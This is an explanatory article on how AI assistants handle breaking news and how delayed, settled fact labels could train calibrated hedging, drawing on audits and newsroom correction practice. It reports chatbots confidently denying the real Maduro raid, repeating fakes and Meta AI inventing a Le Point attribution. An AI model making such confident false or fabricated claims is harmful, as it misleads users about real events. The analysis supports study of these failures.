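# Training AI assistants on news claims whose truth is settled weeks later

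## How assistants get breaking news wrong

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now answer questions about events that are only hours old. About 10% of Americans use them for news at least sometimes, according to *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). First accounts of an event are often incomplete, and some are wrong. Police may later revise a death toll, for example, or an agency may withdraw a statement. Until the facts are settled, an assistant has only provisional reports, which are published accounts that later evidence may confirm, change or overturn. Developers could in principle train assistants for this period by waiting for the facts and then scoring what the assistant wrote beforehand. Such training would have to fix the errors that assistants already make.

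### The Maduro denials

On 3 January 2026 US forces attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, after news organizations had reported the raid, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that the premise of the question was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and suggested that the user had run into misinformation, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant did not make the mistake.

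WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" and blamed old training data. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a cutoff of September 2024, about 16 months before the raid. Marcus, whom WIRED consulted, similarly said that a model on its own stays stuck at the time of its training.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which wrote the CJR article, disagreed. Assistants no longer depend on training data alone. They also use web retrieval, in which software searches the web and gives the model the text of the pages it finds to answer from. When the Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was inconsistent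 decisions about when to search. Searching costs money and slows the answer down, so an automatic router decides whether to search for each question, and the companies do not disclose how. Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computation on it.

The retest is weaker evidence for inconsistency than it looks, because ChatGPT may have been patched before it. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after WIRED did and found the problem apparently fixed, and a patch would also explain the correct answer on 5 January. Whether the model was inconsistent or patched, its first answer was wrong because it didn't look anything up. This fits fairly well with the training cutoff explanation, since without a search the model had only its training text, which ended long before the raid.

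Neither explains why the denial was so confident. Text from 2024 contains almost no evidence about whether something happened in January 2026. A raid to seize a head of state is improbable on any given day, so some doubt was reasonable, but the flat denial was far too strong. Perplexity's answer even contained a clue that its information predated the raid, since it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025."

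These answers lacked calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which she gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. Assistants seldom give numerical probabilities when they write about the news, but their wording implies them. "Police have confirmed" suggests a probability near 100%, "unconfirmed reports suggest" a much lower one, and "that didn't happen" a probability near zero. Anyone who collects enough such statements can check how often the claims described in each wording turn out to be true.

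### When the search works and the report is wrong

A search would probably have fixed the Maduro answers, but it would not help in the following invented case. A passenger train derails. Two hours later, several news sites carry two claims (single checkable statements about an event): (A) a person is in custody, and (B) at least 14 people died. Weeks later, the authorities confirm A and put the official death toll at 9. A toll can rise as rescuers find more victims, but it cannot fall from at least 14 to 9 unless somebody miscounted, so B was already false when the sites published it.

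An assistant could deny that any train had derailed, as ChatGPT denied the raid. It could tell a user at hour two, without qualification, that at least 14 people died. Or it could still give the figure of 14 a month later, when a search would find the official count. Better searching helps with the denial and the stale figure, because in both cases a correct account is already online. At hour two there is no correct toll to find. The most an assistant can do then is signal that the number may change, preferably without casting the same doubt on the arrest.

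Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, has collected real examples of assistants stating false claims without hedging and repeating claims that had already been debunked. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their own article, then again afterwards. In August 2026, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after.

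Some of the early errors included many false details. Grok mistook footage of a blaze beside Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT put the fire in the same city, and gave a street, a date in October 2024 and the Israeli outlet that had supposedly posted the footage first. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model treated a fake picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real.

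Models often corrected their answers once a fact check was published. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture did so, and several corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles. But two Gemini models continued to call an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission real. Grok stopped repeating a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani after the fact check appeared, but then wrongly added that he was not the mayor of New York.

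OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the programming interface rather than the consumer version of ChatGPT, and that its questions had linked to social media posts instead of supplying the image or video itself. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its consumer website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. The point about old models is fair, but the retest is less persuasive. Google ran it after Full Fact got in touch, when the debunking articles were already available, so it doesn't show what the website would have answered on the day. Full Fact reports how many errors it found but not how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated from its figures.

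Most of its cases also involve fakes or miscaptioned videos, which a skilled fact checker could expose the same afternoon. But the derailment toll of 14 is a mistake that reputable outlets report in good faith, and even a highly skilled assistant could not find the true number that day.

### What the audits measured

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test, led from Stanford, in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected articles from six regional BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used a language model to write 25 five-option questions per service per day, 2,100 in total, each about a concrete detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Six chatbots answered every question with web search on, usually within a day of the article's publication.

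Four of the six chatbots scored above 90%. A few years earlier, the best systems with web retrieval scored about 60% on a comparable test. To see how much the answer options had helped, the researchers ran the test for one extra day in April, both with and without the options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70% when the chatbots had to write the answer themselves, which is much closer to how people use them.

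The researchers also planted small errors in English-language questions and gave 100 of these to each of four chatbots. One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were. One of the options repeated, word for word, the BBC's description of the nine victims, but the right choice was "Insufficient information to answer."

| Chatbot | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, false premise | Noticed the false premise |
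|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-5's 19% is barely better than guessing among six options. Grok 4 did best although it noticed fewer planted errors than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude, apparently because its searches often found the right facts anyway. Suzgun and colleagues treat this part as only suggestive because it used four days of questions in one language and one way of planting errors.

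For breaking news, the analysis of the 1,497 wrong answers may matter more than the scores. In 38.8% of them the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in another 32.7% it had found a different source on the same topic with different details. With search switched off, accuracy on the English questions dropped by 31 to 46 percentage points. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always extracted the right answer. That helps anyone asking about a settled fact, but an assistant that faithfully reproduces today's article also reproduces its errors, and better retrieval makes it do so more reliably.

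The audit could not have caught this, because its answer key was the same-day BBC article. Suppose the BBC had covered the invented derailment and printed "at least 14." An assistant that answered 14 would have earned the point, one that declined to give a number would have lost it, and neither score would have changed when the official count came out at 9. The key was also sometimes more definite than the article. In some questions, "more than 34%" in the article became "34%" in the correct option, and the researchers acknowledge that such literal scoring can penalize an answer that is materially right. So the scores above 90% measure how well assistants find and repeat what a good newsroom published that day. Measuring how accurate those answers are after corrections would require a later answer key.

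NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on claims it has already established to be false. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the leading chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Between the two audits, developers gave the chatbots web access and changed them to answer more questions instead of declining, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Both changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions but also let more falsehoods through. In January 2026 the rate was still above 28% across 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That round used only ten false claims, so small changes between audits mean little.

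The most recent of these audits is a test that the US public broadcaster NPR worked on with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026, so none of them covers models released since. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, accurately analyze the premise or its sources in the body, and reach the right conclusion.

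When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Because of the requirement about the start of an answer, NPR did not count this as a success. This seems fair, since many readers would have stopped well before that point.

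Every story in these tests is false, which is a serious problem for training because an assistant could score perfectly by rejecting whatever sounded sensational. ChatGPT's answer about the Maduro raid opened with a direct denial, challenged the premise and blamed misinformation. If the raid had been a hoax, the same answer would have looked like an excellent debunking. To distinguish good judgment from reflexive disbelief, a test must also include surprising claims that turned out to be true.

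### Why a grade given the same day cannot teach doubt

Reinforcement learning is one way developers shape how an assistant answers. The model writes several answers to a question, and a grader gives each one a number called the reward. Over many thousands of rounds, training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's judgments, or a program that compares the answer with a key.

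A person grading answers about the derailment two hours after it happens has the same news reports as the assistant, and those reports support the arrest and the casualty count equally well. One answer states both claims as fact. Another states the arrest as fact but adds that early casualty counts often change. If she checks the answers against the reports, the first matches them better and the second seems needlessly vague. If she prefers caution, she will rate the second higher, but she would do the same for an answer that also hedged on the arrest. She does not know whether the casualty count is true, so her grade can depend only on the wording and her taste.

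The effect builds up over many events. Suppose that of 100 early death tolls, 60 hold and 40 turn out wrong (the numbers are again invented). A grader who works from same-day reports gives the flat answer full marks every time, so the model learns to state tolls flatly. If the grader prefers caution and always rewards the hedge, the model learns to hedge, quite possibly on everything. Both graders give the same reward whether or not the toll held. A grader who waits for the toll to be settled can penalize the flat answer in the 40 cases where it was wrong. If reports of arrests hold up 95 times in 100, flat statements about arrests will rarely lose points, so the model can learn to treat the two kinds of claim differently.

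An experienced editor could reward answers on the day the news breaks, without waiting for the facts to be settled. She knows that first death tolls are unreliable and that a named police spokesperson confirming an arrest can usually be trusted. This would be much faster than waiting, and probably better than nothing, but the model would learn her hunches, including the mistaken ones, and nothing in the procedure would expose the mistakes.

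Graders in a hurry may also judge answers by their polish and citations, and so reward ones that contain factual errors. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on a range of news topics to four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes the firm as saying that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain "buried factual errors." Forum AI studied finished products and did not trace the errors back to training.

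Waiting means keeping track of two times. The first is the cutoff time, when the model answers using only evidence that existed by then. This is separate from the knowledge cutoff, which concerns training data. An assistant with a knowledge cutoff in 2024 can answer at a cutoff time in 2026 if it searches. The second is the settling time, when the evidence is good enough to call the claim true or false, and that verdict is the settled label. For the derailment, the cutoff time is two hours after the crash and the settling time is some weeks later. The settled labels are true for claim A and false for claim B, and the grader applies them to the assistant's unchanged answer from hour two.

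None of the audits above tested this argument about incentives by training a model. Most experiments that train models on later outcomes concern forecasting, where a model gives a probability for an event that has not happened yet. A forecasting question usually comes with a date and a rule for deciding the outcome. The derailment has already happened when the user asks about it, but reliable evidence is missing. Nobody has promised to publish a verdict on claim B by a certain day, and the newspaper that printed the figure 14 may never correct it, since newspapers correct few of their errors.

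## What a good answer says while the facts are unsettled

Before a late verdict can reward anything, a developer has to decide what a good answer at hour two looks like. Take the invented derailment again, and suppose that the news sites attribute the arrest to the police and the toll of at least 14 to rescuers at the scene. A user asks what happened. Here is a bad answer:

> A passenger train derailed this afternoon, killing at least 14 people. Police have arrested the man responsible.

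The answer gives the toll without a source or a time, so the user can't tell that it is an early count. The second sentence also goes beyond claim A, because one word turns a solid claim about an arrest into a claim about guilt. The police have a person in custody, but nobody has reported that this person caused the crash.

An over-hedged answer fails differently:

> Some reports suggest a train may have derailed, possibly with casualties. Police may be holding someone. The situation is still developing, so it's worth checking official sources.

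Nothing here is false, and the user learns almost nothing from it. It casts as much doubt on the derailment, which nobody disputes, as on the casualties, and it leaves out the number she probably wanted. A good answer might read:

> A passenger train derailed at about 2 p.m., and people have died. Police say they are holding one person but have not said why. As of 4 p.m., several news sites were reporting at least 14 deaths, citing rescuers at the scene. First counts after a crash often change, sometimes downward, so this one is provisional. The official toll should follow once the authorities have identified the victims.

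This answer gives the toll the sites report, who gave them the figure and as of when, roughly how likely it is to hold, which detail usually changes, and what would settle it. It cites a source for the arrest but adds no warning, because reports of arrests rarely turn out to be wrong. Provisionality means doubting the claims that the evidence leaves open, and only those. The bad answer and the over-hedged answer both lack it.

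A good answer divides the news into small enough claims. At hour two, "people have died" is nearly certain but "at least 14 people have died" is not, and an assistant that treats them as one claim must either overstate the second or understate the first. "At least" doesn't solve the problem, because it only allows for a rise. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document on how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) recommended words such as "about" and "or more", round numbers and ranges for uncertain quantities. That works well for the Spec's own example, the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, but "or more" can mislead readers about a death toll that is later revised down.

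A casual user doesn't need all five parts. One sentence can keep the difference between the two claims: "People have died, 14 or more by an early unofficial count, and police are holding one person."

Forecasting experiments cover only one of the five parts, estimating how likely the claim is to be true. Success at forecasting is therefore only indirect evidence that a model could learn to divide an event into claims, name the right source for each, and express doubt in the right sentence.

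### Two standards of correctness

An answer can be called correct because its claim proved true or because the evidence at the cutoff time supported it. In breaking news, answers often meet only one of these standards. Adding two rumors to the derailment example illustrates all four combinations of true or false and supported or unsupported. At hour two, anonymous accounts with no apparent connection to the crash post that the train was speeding and that a bomb derailed it. Investigators later find that the train was speeding and that there was no bomb.

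| Evidence at hour two | Later proved true | Later proved false |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the claim | One person is in custody | At least 14 people died |
| Did not support the claim | The train was speeding | A bomb caused the derailment |

The arrest and the bomb are easy cases. Under both standards, an assistant should report the arrest and should not assert the claim about the bomb.

The toll of 14 was a well-supported report that proved false. An assistant that passed it on with its source and a warning did nothing wrong, and a reviewer who blames it for the error is judging with hindsight. An assistant that stated the figure as fact was overconfident, and would have been even if the figure had proved correct.

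The speeding claim turned out to be true, so an assistant that stated it as fact at hour two made a lucky guess. A grader who looks only at the outcome will reward the assistant for repeating an anonymous post, which seems like a serious flaw in training on outcomes.

The flaw shrinks as the number of events grows. Suppose one in five rumors of this kind proves true, and a flat statement earns 1 point if it is true and loses 4 if it is false. A model that asserts five such rumors will, on average, gain 1 point and lose 16. It can't learn to assert only the true one unless something in the evidence distinguishes it from the other four, in which case the evidence supported that rumor. The same averaging applies to early tolls, so over enough similar events, scoring by outcome pushes the model toward what the evidence supports.

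That argument depends on having many similar events, which rare disasters don't provide. It also doesn't address whether the assistant described the evidence honestly. Meta AI's false attribution to Le Point would have been wrong even if the story about Ukrainian soldiers had been true. One sensible approach is to score the assistant's confidence against the settled label and separately check whether the cited sources existed at the cutoff time and contained what the assistant attributed to them. The source check can happen the same day.

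The two standards also distinguish a false premise from an unsupported one. If a user asks at hour two who planted the bomb, a good answer is that no news report or official statement mentions a bomb. Claiming that there was no bomb would require evidence that nobody has yet. ChatGPT's answer about the Maduro raid went from the first kind of claim to the second. In August 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec to clarify how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

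### Withhold, attribute or give a probability

Newsrooms have dealt with unconfirmed reports for much longer than AI developers have, and one of their traditions is to wait. The BBC has long told its journalists that accuracy matters more than speed in news. An assistant that followed this rule strictly would report that people had died but give no death toll until officials published one. In 2025, OpenAI similarly told its assistant to omit a minor detail it was unsure of if the answer didn't need it.

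Waiting for official confirmation makes the most sense when a false claim would hurt someone who could not easily undo the damage, such as a person named as a suspect. The argument for waiting is weaker for the death toll. The user can read "at least 14" on any news site, and an assistant that refuses to mention the figure can't warn her that it may be wrong. Officials also miscount, and some governments hide deaths, so official confirmation is less reliable than it sounds.

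Newsrooms usually compromise by attributing unsettled claims to their sources. The BBC has long accepted, in its guidance on disasters, that first casualty estimates often prove inaccurate. When sources disagree, it tells journalists to report the range or attribute a figure to the most authoritative source. The news agencies AP and Reuters also expect their reporters to make clear where such information comes from.

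One of the Model Spec's examples applies the same idea to an assistant. A user asks why "Acme Company" wants to acquire "XYZ Corporation". OpenAI's approved answer cites reports of Acme's interest, offers possible motives, and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejected an answer that stated the motive as fact and another that only called everything speculation. These answers match the three derailment answers fairly closely.

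Anyone can check an attribution immediately, but it can stay true even when the reported claim turns out to be false, which is a problem for training. "News sites report at least 14 deaths" remains true after the official count comes out at 9. A grader who scored only the literal sentence would never penalize it, and a model could learn to put "reportedly" in front of everything. To teach the model anything about death tolls, the grader has to consider how much confidence the answer placed in the reported number.

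Attribution also leaves the hardest judgment to the reader, which is how likely the claim is to be true. Few people know how often rescuers' first counts turn out to be right. A reader may also count five news sites as five pieces of evidence when all five quote the same rescuer.

If the assistant says "there is about a 60% chance that the toll will hold", a reader knows how seriously to take the toll, and a grader can score the answer later without interpreting its wording. In 2025, however, OpenAI told the assistant to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer asked for them, and to prefer phrases such as "I think" or "it might be". This is reasonable because a percentage suggests precision that the model may not have, and an assistant should probably not say there is a 70% chance that someone is guilty when the police haven't charged them. But one reader may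 take "might" to mean 20% and another 60%.

A developer can combine these positions by using each for a different job. The assistant could attribute claims in its visible answer, record a hidden probability for each claim for the grader, and withhold the few claims, such as a suspect's name, that would do lasting harm if false. This combination is an inference from how newsrooms and forecasters work, and the hidden probability only helps the reader if the wording reflects it. If a model records 60% but writes "14 people died", the reader can't tell that the claim is uncertain.

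The newest developer documents support the aim but do not settle the method. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its model to have and describes itself as playing a crucial role in training. According to Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the constitution counts being calibrated as part of honesty. The passage he quotes gives a reason that applies directly to news: as AIs become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what they are told about the world.

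OpenAI rebuilt its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). The Spec describes a goal, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

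### How sure is sure enough

Calibration alone doesn't tell a developer at what point the assistant may drop the hedge altogether. That depends on what a mistake costs.

Suppose that stating a claim flatly gains *b* if the claim is true and costs *c* if it is false, while leaving the claim out scores zero. If the claim has probability *p* of being true, the expected score of the flat statement is

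*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, the threshold is 0.8. If 95% of arrest reports and 60% of early tolls hold up, as in the invented figures used earlier, the assistant should state the arrest flatly but not the toll.

The threshold rises with the stakes. For someone idly curious about the crash, a false claim might do only twice as much harm as a true one does good, and the threshold falls to about 0.67. But suppose the train hit a tank car full of chlorine, and a woman who lives nearby asks whether she should leave. If the assistant falsely tells her that the crew has contained the leak, she may stay and die. Setting *c* at 99 for her question puts the threshold at 0.99.

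The formula needs to change for the opposite claim, that gas is drifting toward her street. It assumes that silence does no harm, but leaving out a true warning could kill her. If *m* is the harm from that omission, speaking is better than silence when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c* + *m*). With *b* = 1, *c* = 4 and *m* = 95, the threshold is 0.04. The assistant should therefore pass on a warning that has a 5% chance of being true, and say that it is unconfirmed, but it should reassure her only if it is nearly certain. A rule to "be cautious" can't produce both behaviors, because caution means speaking in one case and keeping quiet in the other.

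In 2025, OpenAI also linked expressing uncertainty to the stakes. Its rule of thumb was that an assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and give more explicit warnings where a wrong answer could cause serious harm.

So far the assistant has had only two options, a flat statement or silence. The 2025 Spec also ranked hedged answers. From best to worst, its order was a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI attached no numbers, but a training system would need some. Suppose the five outcomes score 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −4. The expected scores for three kinds of claim are then:

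| Claim | Chance of being true | Stated flatly | Hedged | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 95% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Early death toll | 60% | −1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Anonymous rumor | 20% | −3.00 | −0.30 | 0 |

The best policy is to state the arrest, hedge the toll and leave out the rumor. Hedging scores better than silence when the probability that a claim is true is above 0.5, and stating the claim without a hedge scores better still above 0.875. A model that hedged on everything would lose 0.30 points on every arrest, so this scoring penalizes needless hedging without a separate rule against it. Changing the scores while keeping their order would move both thresholds, and a developer who set the penalty for confident errors too low would again get a model that states death tolls without hedging.

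The order is debatable for news because it puts a hedged wrong answer below no answer. A user who hears "14 or more by an early unofficial count" is arguably better off than one who hears nothing, even if the toll later falls to 9. Two levels of confidence are also crude. Proper scoring rules cover the whole range of probabilities and give a model the best expected score when it reports its real probability.

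An assistant often can't tell which threshold applies, since the same question about the crash may come from a commuter or from somebody whose brother was on the train. This is a good reason to train the assistant's probability estimates separately from its wording. The chance that a reported toll will hold up is the same for both users, and developers can train that estimate against the later outcome, but the outcome doesn't show how much an error would have harmed each user.

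### What hedging does to readers

The obvious objection is that if every answer about the news comes with a warning, readers will learn to skip the warnings, including the one that matters.

The objection holds when the assistant hedges every claim equally. Suppose 5 of 100 arrest reports and 40 of 100 early death tolls prove false. If the assistant hedges on all 200 claims, 22.5% of the hedged claims prove false, and readers can't tell from the hedge which ones are more likely to. If it hedges only on the death tolls, 40% of the hedged claims prove false, compared with 5% of the others, so readers have a reason to notice the hedge.

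Evidence from tornado warnings suggests that people respond less to warnings after many unneeded ones. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Areas differ in other ways that a statistical model may miss, and a caveat about a death toll is much milder than a tornado siren. Still, the study is more relevant to the objection than most research on hedging, because it concerns people who had received warnings for years.

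Experiments on single messages are more reassuring. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words rather than figures. This counts somewhat against OpenAI's 2025 preference for conversational phrases. An assistant that has grounds for a range may lose less trust by giving a death toll as "between 8 and 14" than by saying "the number is uncertain".

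In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The medical questions had known answers, so the result may not carry over to a death toll that nobody knows yet. If it does, the wording of the caveat will matter, and the impersonal style of news writing may be a poor choice.

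Neither experiment tested the objection directly, because neither followed people through weeks of hedged answers. Developers do hear from people who use an assistant for that long. In March 2026, citing user feedback, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model to reduce both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". Reducing both together is the right aim, but user feedback has the same limit as any grade given the same day, because users can tell that a caveat annoyed them before they can know whether it was needed.

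## Finding news claims that were later corrected or retracted

Forecasting researchers can often take their questions from sites that also publish the outcomes. A developer who works with news has to find her own examples of early published claims that later evidence overturned, along with similar claims that held up. Published corrections, saved versions of articles, labeled rumors and fact-check archives each contain some of both. But newsrooms and researchers made these records for other purposes, and a developer who uses them uncritically may teach a model to doubt the wrong claims.

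### When a changed number is not an error

An update records that the world or the count has changed. If rescuers at a hotel fire have found four bodies by 3 p.m. and seven by 6 p.m., a news site that first reported at least four deaths updates the figure. A correction fixes an error, as when a site replaces the derailment toll of "at least 14" with 9. A retraction withdraws a claim or a whole story, as when a site takes back a report that a bomb derailed the train.

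Labeling the report of four deaths as false would penalize an assistant for an accurate answer and teach it that nearly every early casualty figure is wrong, since nearly every one changes. Adding a time to the claim usually makes the label clear. "As of 3 p.m., rescuers had found four bodies" is still true at 6 p.m. Adding a time would not make "at least 14 people died" true. Without a time, "four people died" is harder to label, because the other three victims may already have been dead in the building. A sensible rule is to read early tolls as minimums unless the outlet calls them final.

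Software that checks an answer against a later page can easily treat an update as an error. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared claims in Google's AI-written search summaries with the web pages they cited, but the researchers' crawler saved those pages at a different time from when Google wrote the summaries. If a page about the weather or school closures had changed in between, the software could mark a correct claim as incorrect. The researchers used keywords to find such claims and excluded, among others, 107 from summaries about jobs and education and 126 from summaries about technology. Keywords would not separate updates from corrections in casualty reports, since the words "death toll" appear in both.

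Publishers don't always separate corrections from updates either. *Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) studied how 62 European fact-checking organizations correct their own work and found that 49 did not clearly distinguish the two. In a random sample of 299 correction notices, 57% concerned minor errors and updates that did not change the conclusion, and 21% fixed typing or style. Only 19% changed the verdict or the method behind it.

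### Published corrections

Many correction notices contain little that a developer can use as training data, even though the outlet itself admits what it got wrong. For example, The Washington Times' *Corrections for 2026* (2026) includes an entry with only a link and a sentence noting that an earlier headline had left out a "Mr. Aron". The earlier headline contained no false claim, and the entry doesn't give its exact wording or the time it changed.

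By convention, American journalists correct only objective errors. They leave errors of analysis or emphasis to letters pages and opinion columns, according to Brookings' *Corrections when the news media make mistakes*. Reporting an unconfirmed claim too confidently is arguably an error of emphasis, so an outlet may correct the toll of 14 but is unlikely to publish a notice admitting that it should have sounded less sure.

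The objective errors are often slips. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies the errors in 234 correction articles that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published from 2020 to 2023. It counts 121 wrong words, 79 wrong numbers, 30 errors that required rewriting a phrase, and four grammatical errors. Nikkei had written "Washington State" for Oregon, for example, and "per barrel" for "per gallon". No evidence available that day would have supported Washington over Oregon, so such errors can't teach a model to recognize thin evidence. A few of the corrections are more useful. In one, Nikkei had reported that a budget had gone to Congress when its submission was only expected, and an assistant should learn to avoid that kind of overstatement.

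The researchers also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could find 147 of these errors by reading the articles without searching. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged words that were wrong with the share of wrong words that the model flagged. GPT-5.4 scored 52% on errors the researchers had planted, but only 17% on the real ones. A single article apparently contains few clues to its mistakes.

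Most errors never get a correction notice. Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, measured how many do at ten US newspapers. According to Slate, researchers collected 3,600 locally written news stories and asked a main source named in each one whether the facts were right. About 69% of the sources replied, and they reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories. Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that 130 sources had told the newspaper about an error, and that their complaints led to four corrections.

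Suppose a developer labels every story without a correction as accurate. Of the 2,484 stories, 2,461 have no correction, and 1,197 of those contain an error, so 48.6% of her "accurate" labels are wrong. The error rate across all 2,484 stories is 49.1%, so the absence of a correction is almost no evidence that a story is accurate.

Labels would be more accurate for single claims than for whole stories, because most claims in a flawed story are true. If each story contained 30 checkable claims (an invented figure), about 3.5% of all claims would be false, and a developer who labeled every uncorrected claim as true would be right more than 96% of the time. But roughly 98% of the false claims would also be labeled true. A model can learn when to express doubt only from the false claims, so a model trained on these labels would learn to state nearly everything as certain.

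Maier's data are about twenty years old and cover ordinary local news in print newspapers, so the exact rates may not hold for breaking news online. The study also relied on sources to identify factual errors. Sources can be mistaken or have an interest in disputing a story, but they also can't report errors about things they didn't witness. Most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong age or job title. Similar surveys in Switzerland found factual errors in 60% of stories, compared with 48% in the United States, according to Poynter (2012). That supports Maier's error rate but not his correction rate, for which a current figure is hard to find. News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019) found little research on corrections in the digital age.

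Outlets also differ in how willing they are to correct themselves. The New York Times published an average of one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate attributes the rise to the newspaper's efforts to collect complaints by email and telephone, rather than to worse reporting. After NPR adopted a stricter policy, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years, a jump that a decline in accuracy could hardly explain.

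Maier and his co-researcher Colin Porlezza describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which journalists who correct diligently look less accurate than those who keep quiet. A training set that treats uncorrected claims as true will therefore mislabel some of them. Suppose outlet A publishes 100 false claims and corrects 50, while outlet B publishes 200 and corrects 10. Judged by corrections, A makes five times as many errors as B, although it actually makes half as many. A model trained on those labels would learn to hedge A's reports and trust B's. Comparing claims only within the same outlet reduces the problem, but it is better to look for independent later evidence about every claim, corrected or not.

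Retracted stories are even harder to find. Maier cites the journalist Craig Silverman's observation that news sites often "scrub" their errors, so a whole story can disappear without explanation. News seems to have no register comparable to the Retraction Watch database, which lists withdrawn scientific papers and uses 111 codes for the reasons. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) analyzes 49,268 of the database's entries.

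A model may not learn about a correction even when an official register lists it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examines corrections to EU laws and Internet standards, along with retracted scientific papers. A training dataset that holds a text as first published lacks the correction unless whoever collected the data added it. A developer therefore can't assume that a model has learned which early reports were wrong.

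### Saved versions of articles

A news site can change a false sentence without telling anyone, but an archive that saved both versions will show the change. *NewsEdits* (Spangher, Ren and colleagues, 2022) collected 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles published by 22 English- and French-language outlets between 2006 and 2021. Its software matched sentences across consecutive versions and marked which ones the outlet had added, deleted, edited or moved. At outlets known for breaking news, such as the Associated Press, the median time to an update was under two hours. In the early versions of an article, journalists typically edited about 20% of the sentences and added another 10%.

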